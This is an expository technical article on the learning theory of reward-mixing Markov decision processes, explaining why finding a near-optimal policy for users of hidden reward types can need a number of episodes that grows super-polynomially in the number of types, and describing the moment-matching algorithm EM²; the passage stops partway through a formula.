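# Learning one policy for people with hidden reward types: how the cost grows with the number of types

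## The setting: one policy and several hidden reward types

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its standard theory assumes that the reward function is the same on every trial. Services that deal with people often break that assumption. A website, tutoring program or treatment protocol serves one person after another. These people want different things or respond differently to the same thing, and nobody tells the agent which type of person it is serving. The agent must still learn one policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does well across the population.

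Theorists study a simplified version of this problem, in which the population contains M kinds of user, each with its own reward function, and the agent never learns which kind it is serving. They ask how many users the agent must serve before it can find a good policy. With two kinds, the number is modest. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* that the number needed for high accuracy can grow faster than any polynomial in M. More computing power does not reduce this number, because what the agent lacks is information.

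### Episodes, actions and policies

The usual model of an agent that acts over several steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes one of S states, s, and picks one of A actions, a. It receives a reward r, and the process moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. On a website, the state might be the page a visitor has open, the action the article to suggest next, and the reward a click. An episode is a run of H steps with one user, starting in a state drawn from a fixed distribution ν.

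In an ordinary MDP, an agent needs only the current state and the number of steps left to choose well. The best policy is therefore memoryless and can be written as a table with one action for each state and step. Rewards from earlier in the episode don't help the agent choose, since it already knows (or can learn once and for all) the reward for each action.

### The reward-mixing decision process

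A reward-mixing MDP has one set of states, actions and transitions but several reward functions, one for each type. At the start of each episode, a type m is drawn with probability w_m and stays fixed for all H steps. The mixing weights w_1, …, w_M are the types' shares of the population and sum to 1. The type is called hidden here because the agent never sees it; Kwon, Efroni and colleagues call it a latent context. They introduced the model in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (2021) and solved the case of two equally common types. Their 2022 paper treats any number of types.

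Each type m has a reward model μ_m, where μ_m(s, a, z) is the probability that a user of type m returns the reward z when the agent takes action a in state s. Rewards come from a finite set of Z values, each with absolute value at most 1. In the simplest case the values are 0 for "no click" and 1 for "click". Given the type, the reward at one step is independent of the rewards at other steps. All types share the transition probabilities T and the starting distribution ν, so only the rewards give information about the user's type. In the more general latent MDP, the transitions may also differ between types, which changes how hard the problem is to learn.

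The agent sees a reward only for the action it took, and never learns what the same user would have returned for another action at that moment. This is called bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits", where a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays.

A history-dependent policy may base its next action on everything it has seen so far in the episode: states, actions and rewards. Write V_m(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average, over H steps, from a user of type m. The objective is the average over types:

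V(π) = w_1 · V_1(π) + w_2 · V_2(π) + … + w_M · V_M(π).

Let V_opt be the highest V(π) of any history-dependent policy. A policy is epsilon-optimal if V(π) is within ε of V_opt. A learning algorithm plays K episodes to gather data and then returns a policy. Because the data are random, the theorems require the policy to be epsilon-optimal with probability at least 1 − η, for some small η. The number of episodes needed is the sample complexity. An algorithm that provably meets this requirement gives an upper bound on the sample complexity. An information-theoretic lower bound is a number of episodes below which no algorithm can succeed, whatever its computing power.

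### Where the model came from

Several lines of research have studied hidden types under different names. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026), a paper on decisions under changing hidden factors, lists the Bayes-adaptive MDP as a related model and traces it to work by Martin in 1965. Brunskill and Li (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, drew each task from a finite set of MDPs and gave the example of a tutoring system with honors, standard and remedial students. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, considered anonymous website visitors, though for simplicity they let transitions vary by type but kept rewards the same. In *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity*, Steimle (2019) sought a single treatment policy for when published models of cardiovascular risk conflict. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent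 MDPs*, grouped these models and the hidden-model MDP under one heading.

Much of the earlier learning theory relied on long episodes. An agent that spends enough time with each user can cluster the episodes by type and then treat each cluster as an ordinary MDP. This requires separation, a minimum difference between the types' observable behaviour that allows the agent to identify the type from an episode. Brunskill and Li assumed a known gap between every two tasks. H must also be well above S × A, so that the agent can try each action in each state several times with the same user. With 100 states and 10 actions, that means several thousand steps per person, so a visit that ends after five pages is far too short. The work on reward-mixing MDPs treats short episodes as the normal case, and the agent may then have to learn from users whose type it never identifies.

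### Why past rewards matter

In a simple example, there are two equally common types, two actions a and b, and episodes of two steps. Type 1 gives a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b, and type 2 does the reverse. A policy that ignores rewards earns 1/2 on average at each step, for a total of 1.0. An agent that uses its rewards can play a first, then repeat it if the reward was 1 and switch to b if it was 0. It earns 1 + 1 with type 1 and 0 + 1 with type 2, so its average total is 1.5. No policy can do better, because the expected reward is 1/2 on the first step and at most 1 on the second.

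An agent that knew the type from the start would earn 2.0. The learner loses the missing 0.5 while finding out the user's type, and this loss recurs with every new user. Hallak and colleagues made the same point about agents in general, that the total shortfall relative to an all-knowing agent grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The reward-mixing theory therefore compares the learner with V_opt, the best that a policy can do without being told the type.

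In a second population, a fair coin flip determines whether each action gives a reward of 1 or 0, for every user, so every policy earns 1.0 on average. Each action's average reward is 1/2 in both populations. An agent could therefore play a once with each of a million users, play b once with each of a million more, and still not know whether any policy can earn 1.5.

The "repeat if paid, else switch" rule does no harm among coin flippers, but it does in a third population, so the agent can't use it by default. Suppose the two steps take place in different states, such as two pages of a site. Type 1 pays for a on the first page and b on the second, while type 2 pays for b on the first page and a on the second. All averages are again 1/2. The rule now earns 1 + 0 with type 1 and 0 + 0 with type 2, an average of 0.5, which is worse than ignoring the rewards. The best rule is the opposite, to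 switch after a success and repeat after a failure, and it earns 1.5 on average.

| Population | Average reward of each action | Probability that a pays at both steps | "Repeat if paid, else switch" | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed types | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Coin flips | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Types that reverse on page two | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The middle column of the table shows a difference between the populations that the averages leave out. If the agent plays a at both steps with the same user, the first population returns two successes half the time and two failures otherwise. The coin flippers return two successes a quarter of the time, and the third population never does. A few such episodes are enough to tell the populations apart. Coin flippers have only one chance in 1,024 of returning two matching rewards in each of ten episodes, whereas opposed types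 always do. The learner must therefore estimate how rewards occur together within an episode, which it cannot do from single rewards pooled across many users.

The 2021 latent-MDP paper by Kwon and colleagues shows that the best memoryless policy, which ignores the rewards it has received, earns at least 1/M of V_opt when rewards are never negative. No policy can earn more from a type than the policy made for that type alone, so V_opt is at most a sum of M terms, one for each type. The largest term is at least 1/M of the sum, and an agent that treats everybody as that type earns at least the largest term. The best memoryless policy can earn little more than this bound. Suppose there are ten equally common types, each type gives a reward of 1 for a different one of ten actions, and episodes last 1,000 steps. A memoryless policy earns 100, while a policy that tries the actions in turn until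 one is rewarded, and then repeats it, earns 995.5.

### The belief over types

An agent that knows the mixing weights and the reward models can compress the whole history into M numbers. Its belief b(m) is the probability, in the light of the episode so far, that the current user has type m. At the start b(m) = w_m. After the agent takes action a in state s and receives reward r, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

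b_new(m) = b(m) · μ_m(s, a, r) ÷ [ b(1) · μ_1(s, a, r) + … + b(M) · μ_M(s, a, r) ].

Each type gains or loses weight according to how probable the observed reward was under that type, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. In a latent MDP, the product for each type m also contains the probability of the observed transition under m. When the types share transitions, this factor is the same in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

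Suppose that action a yields a reward with probability 0.9 for type 1 and 0.2 for type 2, and that the types are equally common. After one success, the belief in type 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), about 0.82. If the next play of a fails, the belief falls to (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.36, below the initial 0.5. In the example with opposed types, a single reward moves the belief to 0 or 1, while in the example with coin flippers the belief never changes.

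The state, the belief and the number of steps left are together enough to choose the best action. That action can differ from the one with the highest immediate reward, because an action that gives slightly less reward now but distinguishes the types better may lead to more reward over the rest of the episode.

The rule requires w_m and μ_m, which the learner does not know at the start. Testing policies directly, without estimating these parameters, is impractical because there are far too many policies. With one state, two actions, rewards of 0 or 1 and ten steps, a policy that reacts to past rewards must specify an action for each of 1,023 possible reward histories, so there are 2^1023 such policies. The learner needs a quantity that it can estimate from short episodes and that determines the value of every policy.

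### Moments

Write x for a state-action pair (s, a). Take d such pairs, x_1 to x_d, and a reward for each, z_1 to z_d. The moment of degree d is the probability, averaged over types, that one user returns all these rewards at those pairs:

Mom(x, z) = w_1 · μ_1(x_1, z_1) · … · μ_1(x_d, z_d) + … + w_M · μ_M(x_1, z_1) · … · μ_M(x_d, z_d).

To compute a moment, we multiply within each type and then average the products across types. Moments of degree one are the ordinary averages. In the table above, the probability that a gives a reward at both steps is a moment of degree two. To estimate a moment of degree d, the learner needs episodes that pass through all d pairs with the same user, and it counts how often the given rewards occur together.

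The probability of a complete episode is the product of the transition probabilities, the probabilities of the policy's choices, and the moment of degree H for the pairs and rewards that occurred. Only the moment depends on the hidden types. If two populations share the same transitions and agree on all moments up to degree H, then every policy produces the same distribution of episodes and earns the same expected reward in both. No experiment can tell the two populations apart, and an agent that wants only a good policy doesn't need to.

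Real estimates agree only approximately, so we need a measure of closeness. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For the pair of rewards from playing a twice, the distance between opposed types and coin flippers is 1/2, because the two rewards are equal with probability 1 for opposed types and 1/2 for coin flippers. Kwon and colleagues use this distance in their 2022 paper to relate differences in data to differences in policy values. A policy's values in two populations differ by at most 2H times the total variation distance between the distributions of episodes it generates in them. So if a learner finds a model whose episodes are distributed close to the real ones under every policy, the best policy for the model is nearly the best for the real users.

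Two populations match moments up to degree d when all their moments of degree d or lower are equal. Opposed types and coin flippers match at degree one but differ at degree two. Researchers use moment matching to build populations that are hard to tell apart, and to learn a model by searching for one whose moments agree with the estimates. In both uses, the number of moments grows exponentially with the degree. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 50 state-action pairs at which to estimate a moment of degree one, 2,500 sequences of two pairs for degree two, and 125,000 sequences of three pairs for degree three.

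### Episodes, computation and identification

Calling a population "learnable" can be a claim about how many episodes learning takes, how much computation it takes, or whether the types themselves can be recovered. Settling one of these questions may do little to settle the others.

The sample complexity measures the number of episodes, not the amount of computation. For a service that deals with people, episodes are often the harder limit, because each one takes a real user's time and more computing power does not provide more users.

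Computation is needed both to fit a model to the estimated moments and to plan, which means finding the best policy for the fitted model. Planning is hard even when the model is exactly right. A process with hidden types is a special case of a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state and, in this case, doesn't see the type. Exact planning for partially observable MDPs with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, as Brice, Cano and colleagues (2026) recall in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*. PSPACE-complete problems can be solved with polynomial memory, but no known method solves them in polynomial time. Exact planning is still PSPACE-hard in general for latent MDPs, where the hidden part is a fixed type. One standard method for approximate planning has a running time exponential in M but only proportional to H, S and A, which is tolerable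 for two or three types. For two equally common types, Kwon and colleagues gave a procedure that does both the fitting and the planning in polynomial time. For larger M, their 2022 paper bounds the number of episodes but leaves open how to find a matching model efficiently; trying all candidates may take time exponential in S × A.

The types and their shares are identifiable if unlimited data would determine them, and often it would not. If episodes last one step, a mix of users with opposed preferences looks the same as a population that responds at random. Longer episodes help only if they include the right combinations of state-action pairs. In a process that never returns to the same state, no episode tries the same action in the same state twice, so moments that repeat a pair cannot be estimated. For example, half the users might like an article with probability 0.9 and the rest with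 probability 0.1, or all of them might like it with probability 0.5. Showing the article once to each user would produce the same distribution of responses in both cases.

This failure need not hurt the policy, because no policy can exploit a difference that no episode can reveal. Kwon and colleagues therefore designed their general algorithm to match the distribution of episodes rather than recover the true types. Recovering the types would take more episodes even where it is possible. For two types, learning the model itself to accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ episodes, while learning a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of 1/ε². Finding out what the users value, or how many of them hold each view, is therefore a different task from serving them well, and a successful policy is not evidence that anyone has learned what users value or how many hold each view.

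Identifiability does not guarantee fast learning. Two populations may agree on all moments up to some high degree and differ only in higher ones. Unlimited data would separate them, but the learner's episodes look the same in both until it happens to try the right long sequence of actions with a single user.

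## Why the cost grows: hiding the answer in high-order correlations

Kwon and colleagues prove their lower bound by constructing populations of this kind, in which one sequence of actions produces rewards with a pattern and every other sequence produces rewards that look exactly like coin flips. With A actions and H steps, there are A^H sequences to search, so the task becomes exponentially harder as the sequence gets longer. The number of hidden types, M, limits how long the sequence can be, so M appears in the exponent.

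### One correct action per step

The process moves through a fixed sequence of states whatever the agent does, so there is nothing to learn about transitions. In each state the agent picks one of A actions and receives a reward of 0 or 1. All but one of these actions give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the type. The remaining action, which Kwon and colleagues call the correct one, gives type m a reward of 1 with probability μ_m(t) at step t.

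Averaged over the types, a correct action's reward is 1/2, the same as any other action's. Correct actions matter only because their rewards are correlated with one another, and the types must be chosen so that this correlation appears only when all H correct actions occur in the same episode. This means that every moment of degree q < H along the correct actions must equal (1/2)^q, as it would for independent fair coins, while the moment of degree H must differ from (1/2)^H.

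### Four types and three steps

Four types are enough to hide a sequence of three actions. Suppose each visitor to a website sees three pages, and the agent chooses one of ten articles for each page. One article per page is correct. The four types are equally common, and they respond to the correct articles as follows, where 1 means a click.

| Type | Correct article, page 1 | Correct article, page 2 | Correct article, page 3 |
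|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two of the four types click on any one page, so the moment of degree one is 1/2. Only type 1 clicks on both pages of any pair, so the moment of degree two is 1/4, as it would be for two independent fair coins. The other three patterns on a pair (a click on only the first page, only the second, or neither) also come from one type each, so all four patterns have probability 1/4. Type 1 is also the only type that clicks on all three pages, so the moment of degree three is 1/4, whereas three independent fair coins would give 1/8.

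Now suppose the agent shows the correct article on pages 1 and 3 and a wrong one on page 2. The first and third responses behave like two independent fair coin flips, and the second is a separate flip, so each of the eight possible patterns has probability 1/8. The same holds for any sequence with at least one wrong article, so 999 of the 1,000 sequences produce exactly the data that a population of coin flippers would produce.

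Finding the remaining sequence raises the average total reward from 1.5 to 1.75. The best policy shows the correct articles on the first two pages and earns 1/2 on each, on average. If the visitor clicked both or neither, the visitor has type 1 or type 4 and is certain to click the correct article on page 3. If the visitor clicked exactly one, the correct article on page 3 will get no click, so the agent shows any other article and earns 1/2 on average. The average total is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 + (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1.75.

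A learner can try at most K of the 1,000 sequences in K episodes. Until it tries the correct one, the responses are coin flips that don't help it tell which untried sequence is correct. If all 1,000 are equally likely to be correct, the learner needs about 667 episodes to have tried the correct one with probability 2/3. Recognising it takes longer. The correct sequence always yields an odd number of clicks, while a wrong one yields an even number half the time. A learner that knows this rule therefore needs two plays on average to discard a wrong sequence, and about 2,000 episodes to discard all 999.

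If each correct article left its own trace, the learner could test the 30 combinations of page and article separately and assemble the sequence from the results. Similarly, a combination lock with three dials of ten digits takes at most 30 trials if each dial clicks at its right digit, but up to 1,000 if nothing clicks until all three are right. Matching the lower moments to those of fair coins removes the individual traces, so the learner cannot test the articles separately.

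### Longer sequences from more types

The four types are all the strings of three zeros and ones that contain an even number of zeros. The same construction works for any length d, with all such strings of length d as equally common types. Any d − 1 entries of a string can take any values, and the rule then fixes the remaining entry. So the rewards for any d − 1 correct actions behave like independent fair coin flips, but the probability that all d correct actions give a reward is 1/2^(d−1), twice what it would be for independent flips.

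There are M = 2^(d−1) such strings, so d = 1 + log2 M. The best policy plays the first d − 1 correct actions and then knows the reward for the last one. This reward is 1 half the time, and otherwise the agent takes a coin-flip reward instead, so the gain over a policy that ignores the sequence is 1/4 at every length. To achieve this gain, a learner must search A^d sequences, which takes on the order of A^(1 + log2 M) episodes. With ten actions, that means 100,000 sequences for 16 types and ten million for 64. This figure is calculated from the construction and is not one of Kwon and colleagues' theorems, but it applies at a gap of 1/4, which is large enough to matter.

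The expression A^(1 + log2 M) equals A × M^(log2 A), so for a fixed number of actions A it is only a polynomial in M, although its degree rises with A. For ten actions, it is about 10 × M^3.3. A stronger result needs a sequence whose length grows faster than log M.

For any d − 1 correct actions to look like fair coins, all 2^(d−1) patterns of reward must be equally common. A type that always gives the same response to the same action produces only one pattern, so a population of such types needs at least 2^(d−1) of them. Letting some types reward some correct actions with probability 1/2 changes little. Chen and Moitra (2019), in *Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm*, proved that when every probability is 0, 1/2 or 1, the moments of degree up to about 2 log M determine the whole distribution of rewards for M types. Hiding the answer in longer sequences therefore requires types with other reward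 probabilities.

### The algebra of hiding

The average reward of the correct action at step t for type m differs from that of a fair coin by v_t(m) = μ_m(t) − 1/2, so each step gives a list of M numbers, one for each type. Chen and Moitra show that the moments along the correct actions equal those of fair coins up to degree d − 1 exactly when, for every set of at most d − 1 steps, the entry-by-entry product of the lists averages to zero over the types. The moment of degree d then differs from (1/2)^d by the average over the types of the product of all d lists.

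In the example with four types, the lists are:

- v_1 = (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2)
- v_2 = (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2)
- v_3 = (1/2, −1/2, −1/2, 1/2)

Each list sums to zero. The product of the first two is (1/4, −1/4, −1/4, 1/4), which also sums to zero, and so do the products of the other pairs. The product of all three is 1/8 for every type, which is the difference between the moment of 1/4 and the coin value of 1/8.

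Finding the longest sequence that M types can hide has thus become a question in linear algebra. How many lists of M numbers can there be if the product of all of them has a nonzero sum but the product of any smaller selection sums to zero? Chen and Moitra call M an obvious upper bound on the answer. A short argument shows why. Suppose there were M + 1 lists, and let λ_i be the deviation of type i at step i. Consider the product

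(v_1 − λ_1) · (v_2 − λ_2) · … · (v_M − λ_M) · v_(M+1).

The expression is zero for every type, because type i makes the i-th factor zero. Multiplying it out gives the product of all M + 1 lists plus shorter products, each of which contains v_(M+1). The whole expression averages to zero, and the shorter products do too by assumption, so the full product must also average to zero. The sequence would then look like coin flips even when played in full, so there would be nothing to find.

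Coming close to M is easy if two populations only have to resemble each other. Suppose that in one population a quarter of the users never click on a correct article and the rest click with probability 2/3, while in the other a quarter always click and the rest click with probability 1/3. Both populations have a first moment of 1/2 and a second moment of 1/3, and they first differ at the third, which is 2/9 in one and 5/18 in the other. Adding types extends the agreement in proportion. Chen and Moitra point out that pairs like this do not yield the lower bound. Two independent fair coins both come up heads with probability 1/4, but here a user clicks on two correct articles with probability 1/3, so a learner could find the correct actions two at a time and then play the full sequence as often as it liked. To hide the sequence, the clicks must agree with independent coins, which is a stricter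 condition than agreement between the two populations.

### A construction with the square root of M

Chen and Moitra use cancellation to meet the stricter condition with M = d² types, so a population of M types can hide a sequence of √M steps.

Take d = 3 first, and look only at the first two steps. Choose a number x and let one main type deviate by x at both steps. Its deviations multiply to x², so on its own it would leave a trace in the pair. Two helper types remove the trace:

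| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main type | x | x | x² |
| Helper 1 | −x | x | −x² |
| Helper 2 | 0 | −2x | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For general d, the construction uses d different numbers x_1, …, x_d, each with one main type and d − 1 helpers, for d² types in all. For any selection of q of the first d − 1 steps, the main type for x_i contributes x_i^q to the sum and its helpers together contribute −x_i^q. These cancel, so every product of lists from the first d − 1 steps sums to zero.

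The product of the last step's list with any incomplete selection of the earlier lists must then sum to zero, but its product with all of them must not. Such a list exists unless the product of all the earlier lists is a weighted sum of the shorter products. That is impossible even on the main types alone, where the full product has entries x_i^(d−1) and the shorter products have lower powers of the same numbers. If a weighted sum of lower powers equalled x^(d−1) at all d numbers, a polynomial of degree d − 1 would have d different roots, which is impossible.

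The final step is to shrink all the deviations until every probability lies between 0 and 1, which also shrinks the trace left in the full sequence. A helper's deviation can be d − 1 times as large as the main type's, so the numbers x_i have to be small, and the trace is a product of d such numbers. Chen and Moitra give a lower bound of about (2d)^(−2d) on its size, without trying to find the best value.

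### What the sequence is worth

Kwon and colleagues place this construction inside a reward-mixing MDP with H = d steps. The degree-d moment exceeds its fair-coin value of (1/2)^d by ε, so the probability that all d correct actions give a reward is (1/2)^d + ε. They use the same ε for the accuracy required of the learner.

If we change one reward in a full pattern from 1 to 0, the probabilities of the old and new patterns must add up to (1/2)^(d−1), because the other d − 1 rewards behave like independent fair coin flips. If the old pattern has an excess of ε, the new one must therefore have a deficit of ε. Each further change from 1 to 0 reverses the sign again, so a pattern's probability is (1/2)^d + ε when it contains an even number of zeros and (1/2)^d − ε when it contains an odd number.

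The first d − 1 rewards tell the agent which way the last one leans. If they contain an even number of zeros, the last correct action pays with probability 1/2 + ε · 2^(d−1), and otherwise with probability 1/2 − ε · 2^(d−1). The best policy plays the correct action in the first case and a coin flip in the second. The two cases are equally likely, so its total is

d/2 + ε · 2^(d−2).

With four types, d is 3 and ε is 1/8, which gives 1.5 + 0.25, the figure found earlier.

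A policy earns more than d/2 only in episodes where it plays the whole correct sequence, and the excess is at most ε · 2^(d−1). Kwon and colleagues conclude that any policy within ε of the best must play the correct sequence with probability at least 1/4. Even the best policy plays it only half the time, since it avoids the last correct action when the rewards favor a different one. An algorithm that returns a near-optimal policy has therefore found the hidden sequence, so any lower bound for finding the sequence also applies to learning a near-optimal policy.

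### Why no learner can search faster

The proof covers every possible learner, including one that adapts its exploration after each reward, by comparing two populations. In the first, the reward for every action is a fair coin flip, whatever the person's type. In the second, the types' rewards hide a correct sequence of actions. If a learner succeeds in both populations, we can tell them apart by running the learner, playing the policy it returns for more episodes, and checking whether that policy earns more than d/2.

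To measure how much the data differ between the populations, Kwon and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, KL(P, Q) is the average, over data drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable the data are under P than under Q. It is zero when the two distributions are equal. Let N_x be the number of the K episodes in which the learner plays the sequence x, and let E_1 denote an average taken in the first population. Then

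KL(all data in population 1, all data in population 2) = sum over x of E_1[N_x] · KL(rewards from x in population 1, rewards from x in population 2).

This is the information identity for bandit feedback. It holds because the probability of a set of episodes is a product of transition, choice and reward probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same in both populations, and so are the choice probabilities, since a learner that has seen the same history makes each choice with the same probability. These factors cancel in the ratio of the two populations' probabilities, so only the rewards contribute.

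A wrong sequence gives rewards with the same distribution in both populations, so its term in the sum is zero. Each play of the correct sequence provides about 2ε₀² of information, where ε₀ = ε · 2^(d−1) is the lean of the last reward. The left side therefore grows only when the learner plays the correct sequence, which it cannot recognise in advance.

In the first population, no sequence is special. The learner has K episodes to divide among A^d sequences, so at least one sequence gets K/A^d plays or fewer on average. Kwon and colleagues make that sequence the correct one, so the total information is at most about (K/A^d) · 2ε₀².

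The last step is the two-point method of the statistician Lucien Le Cam, which derives a lower bound from two cases that a successful procedure would have to distinguish. Suppose the test announces a hidden sequence with probability at least 2/3 when there is one and at most 1/3 when there is none. The total variation distance between the two sets of data must then be at least 1/3. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the divergence must be at least 2/9. Putting the two bounds together gives

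K ≥ A^d / (9ε₀²),

where K includes the extra episodes used for checking the policy. Those number about 1/ε₀², which is negligible beside the search.

The argument holds even if the learner knows the construction. A learner that knew every μ_m(t), and lacked only the knowledge of which actions are correct, would face the same search.

### From A to SA

So far each step has had just one state, so the bound has not depended on the number of states, S. Kwon and colleagues bring S into the bound with a technique from their earlier work on latent MDPs, which they outline only briefly. They replace each single choice with a short walk through a tree of states. At each branch the agent's action determines where it goes next, and only the choice at the end of the walk can be correct.

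With ten actions, a tree with one root, ten states below it and a hundred below those has 111 states. The agent takes two actions to reach one of the hundred end states and a third action there, so the tree works like a single step with 1,000 actions. Three such trees in a row make a process with 333 states and nine steps, and the number of hidden choices rises from 10³ to 1,000³, or a billion. The population still needs only four types. In general, each stage has about SA/d effective actions, but the episodes are longer.

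With this addition, Kwon and colleagues obtain their theorem. There is a constant C and a class of reward-mixing MDPs for which any algorithm that finds an ε-optimal policy, with ε below M^(−C√M), needs at least

(SA)^Ω(√M) / ε²

episodes. The symbol Ω(√M) stands for some quantity that is at least a constant multiple of √M. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, the conference version of the paper, give the same bound.

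### How much the tiny epsilon takes away

The condition on ε is very restrictive. The table compares the two ways of hiding a sequence of length d. The gain is how much more reward per episode the best policy earns by knowing the sequence. For Chen and Moitra's construction, it is computed from their guaranteed excess of (2d)^(−2d).

| Length d | Sequences with 10 actions | Types needed, parity rule | Gain, parity rule | Types needed, Chen and Moitra | Gain, Chen and Moitra |
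|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10³ | 4 | 0.25 | 9 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 10⁵ | 16 | 0.25 | 25 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 7 | 10⁷ | 64 | 0.25 | 49 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 512 | 0.25 | 100 | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 524,288 | 0.25 | 400 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |

With 100 types, the √M construction hides ten steps, but finding them adds only about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ to a total reward of 5, which is too little for any service to notice. The parity rule needs more than five times as many types to hide ten steps, but an operator might care about its gain. For populations of fewer than 49 types, the parity rule hides a sequence at least as long as Chen and Moitra's explicit construction does. (They mention a version that would reduce the number of types by a constant factor.) When their construction first hides a longer sequence than the parity rule, its guaranteed gain is already down to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

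The theorem's bound multiplies two factors, 1/ε² and (SA)^Ω(√M). The first is large in any problem that demands an accuracy of M^(−C√M). Learning even the average reward of a single action to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes, which for such an ε grows faster than any polynomial in M. The second factor comes from the search for the sequence. Kwon and colleagues note that (2d)^(−2d) can be much larger than (SA)^(−Ω(√M)). When the process has many more state-action pairs than the population has types, the search requires far more episodes than the accuracy alone would.

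The theorem therefore rules out any algorithm that guarantees an ε-optimal policy for every reward-mixing MDP and every ε with a number of episodes polynomial in M, S, A, H and 1/ε. It gives no bound at a moderate accuracy, such as a tenth of a click per visit, and Chen and Moitra say that their construction breaks down for larger ε. The parity rule still applies there. Combined with the trees of states, it implies that learning takes roughly (SA/d)^(1 + log2 M) episodes in the worst case, again as a calculation from the construction. That is already a billion episodes for the four types and 333 states above, so a few types can require very many episodes even if an ε of 10⁻²⁴ is too small to matter in practice.

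### If the agent could see every reward

The search is hard because each episode tests only one sequence. Suppose instead that the agent learned, after each visit, how the visitor would have responded to all ten articles on each of the three pages. With this full feedback, each visitor tests all 1,000 sequences at once. A wrong sequence has a one-half chance of showing an even number of clicks for each visitor, which rules it out, so about 999/2^n wrong sequences survive n visitors. After ten visitors about one is left, and after twenty the chance that any survives is about one in a thousand. Full feedback therefore needs about twenty visitors to find the right sequence, compared with at least several hundred under bandit feedback.

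Kwon and colleagues observe that, with full feedback, a number of episodes polynomial in M is also enough in general. The learner runs a tournament between candidate populations. It lists candidates on a grid fine enough that one must be close to the truth, then compares them in pairs on events whose probabilities differ between the two. The number of samples it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With M types and n = SA state-action pairs, each candidate has about M · n reward probabilities. The number of candidates is therefore exponential in M · n, but its logarithm is only slightly more than proportional to M · n.

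A tournament does not work with bandit feedback because each policy produces its own distribution of episodes, whereas under full feedback the data are the same whatever the agent does, so one set of episodes is enough to judge every policy. As Kwon and colleagues note, a tournament can find a model that fits the data from one policy with a polynomial number of episodes. But that model may be wrong about the policy that plays the hidden sequence, and there are far too many history-dependent policies to run a separate tournament for each.

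With full feedback, the learner needs little data, but the computation is still hard because it would have to work through an exponential list of candidates. Chen and Moitra's result was originally about this computational difficulty. They studied samples in which every coordinate is visible, and asked how hard it is to find the few coordinates whose values are correlated. Their lower bound applies to statistical query algorithms, which work from estimated averages and never examine individual samples. For n coordinates and M types, such an algorithm must make at least n^(c√M) queries for some constant c, if the queries have limited precision and the target accuracy is again very small. In their setting, the algorithm searches for the correlated coordinates in data it already has. With bandit feedback, the agent has to spend an episode on each set of coordinates it checks, so the search requires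 many interactions with users.

Real services seldom get full feedback, but asking each visitor to rate all ten articles would bring them closer to it. In the hard cases in this section, these extra ratings would help far more than a proportional increase in visitors.

### Between the square root of M and M

The best general algorithm has an exponent of 2M − 1 when episodes are long enough, while the exponent in the lower bound is a constant multiple of √M. For two equally common types, the upper and lower bounds have the same exponent in A, because the parity rule with d = 2 gives A² sequences and the known algorithm needs on the order of (SA)² episodes. With 100 types, the algorithm's exponent is 199 and the lower bound's is on the order of 10, which is a very wide gap.

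A better answer to the question about lists of numbers would raise the lower bound. For example, if M types could hide a sequence of M/2 steps, the argument from the information identity onwards would still hold, with M/2 in place of √M and its own condition on ε. Chen and Moitra write that it is unclear what the right answer should be. They add, without giving the proof, that an upper bound on the running time also depends on this quantity when every coordinate of the samples is visible and the moments are known exactly. Work on the algebraic question could therefore help improve either bound, though moments estimated from real episodes are never exact.

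Long sequences are no longer difficult to build if the transitions can vary by type. *RL for Latent MDPs* gave a construction in 2021 in which n types are enough to hide a sequence of n actions, and *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) reviews it. So far, no construction of that strength is known for types that differ only in their rewards. Kwon and colleagues left this gap for future work, and it appears to be still open, although a result on mixtures of distributions from outside reinforcement learning could narrow it.

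## Learning by estimating and matching moments

The exponent of 2M − 1 comes from EM² (Estimate and Match Moments), an algorithm that Kwon and colleagues published together with their lower bound in 2022. EM² estimates every moment up to a certain degree d and then relies on a theorem that these moments are enough to predict how any policy would perform. It has four steps:

1. Explore until every combination of up to d state-action pairs has enough samples, given how often any policy can reach it.
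2. Estimate the moments of each combination from these samples, with an error bar on each estimate.
3. Find any population of M types whose moments lie within all the error bars.
4. Return the best policy for that population.

The degree d is 2M − 1, or the episode length H if that is smaller. Kwon and colleagues prove that EM² returns an ε-optimal policy with high probability after about

(SA)^d / ε² × poly(d, H, Z)^d

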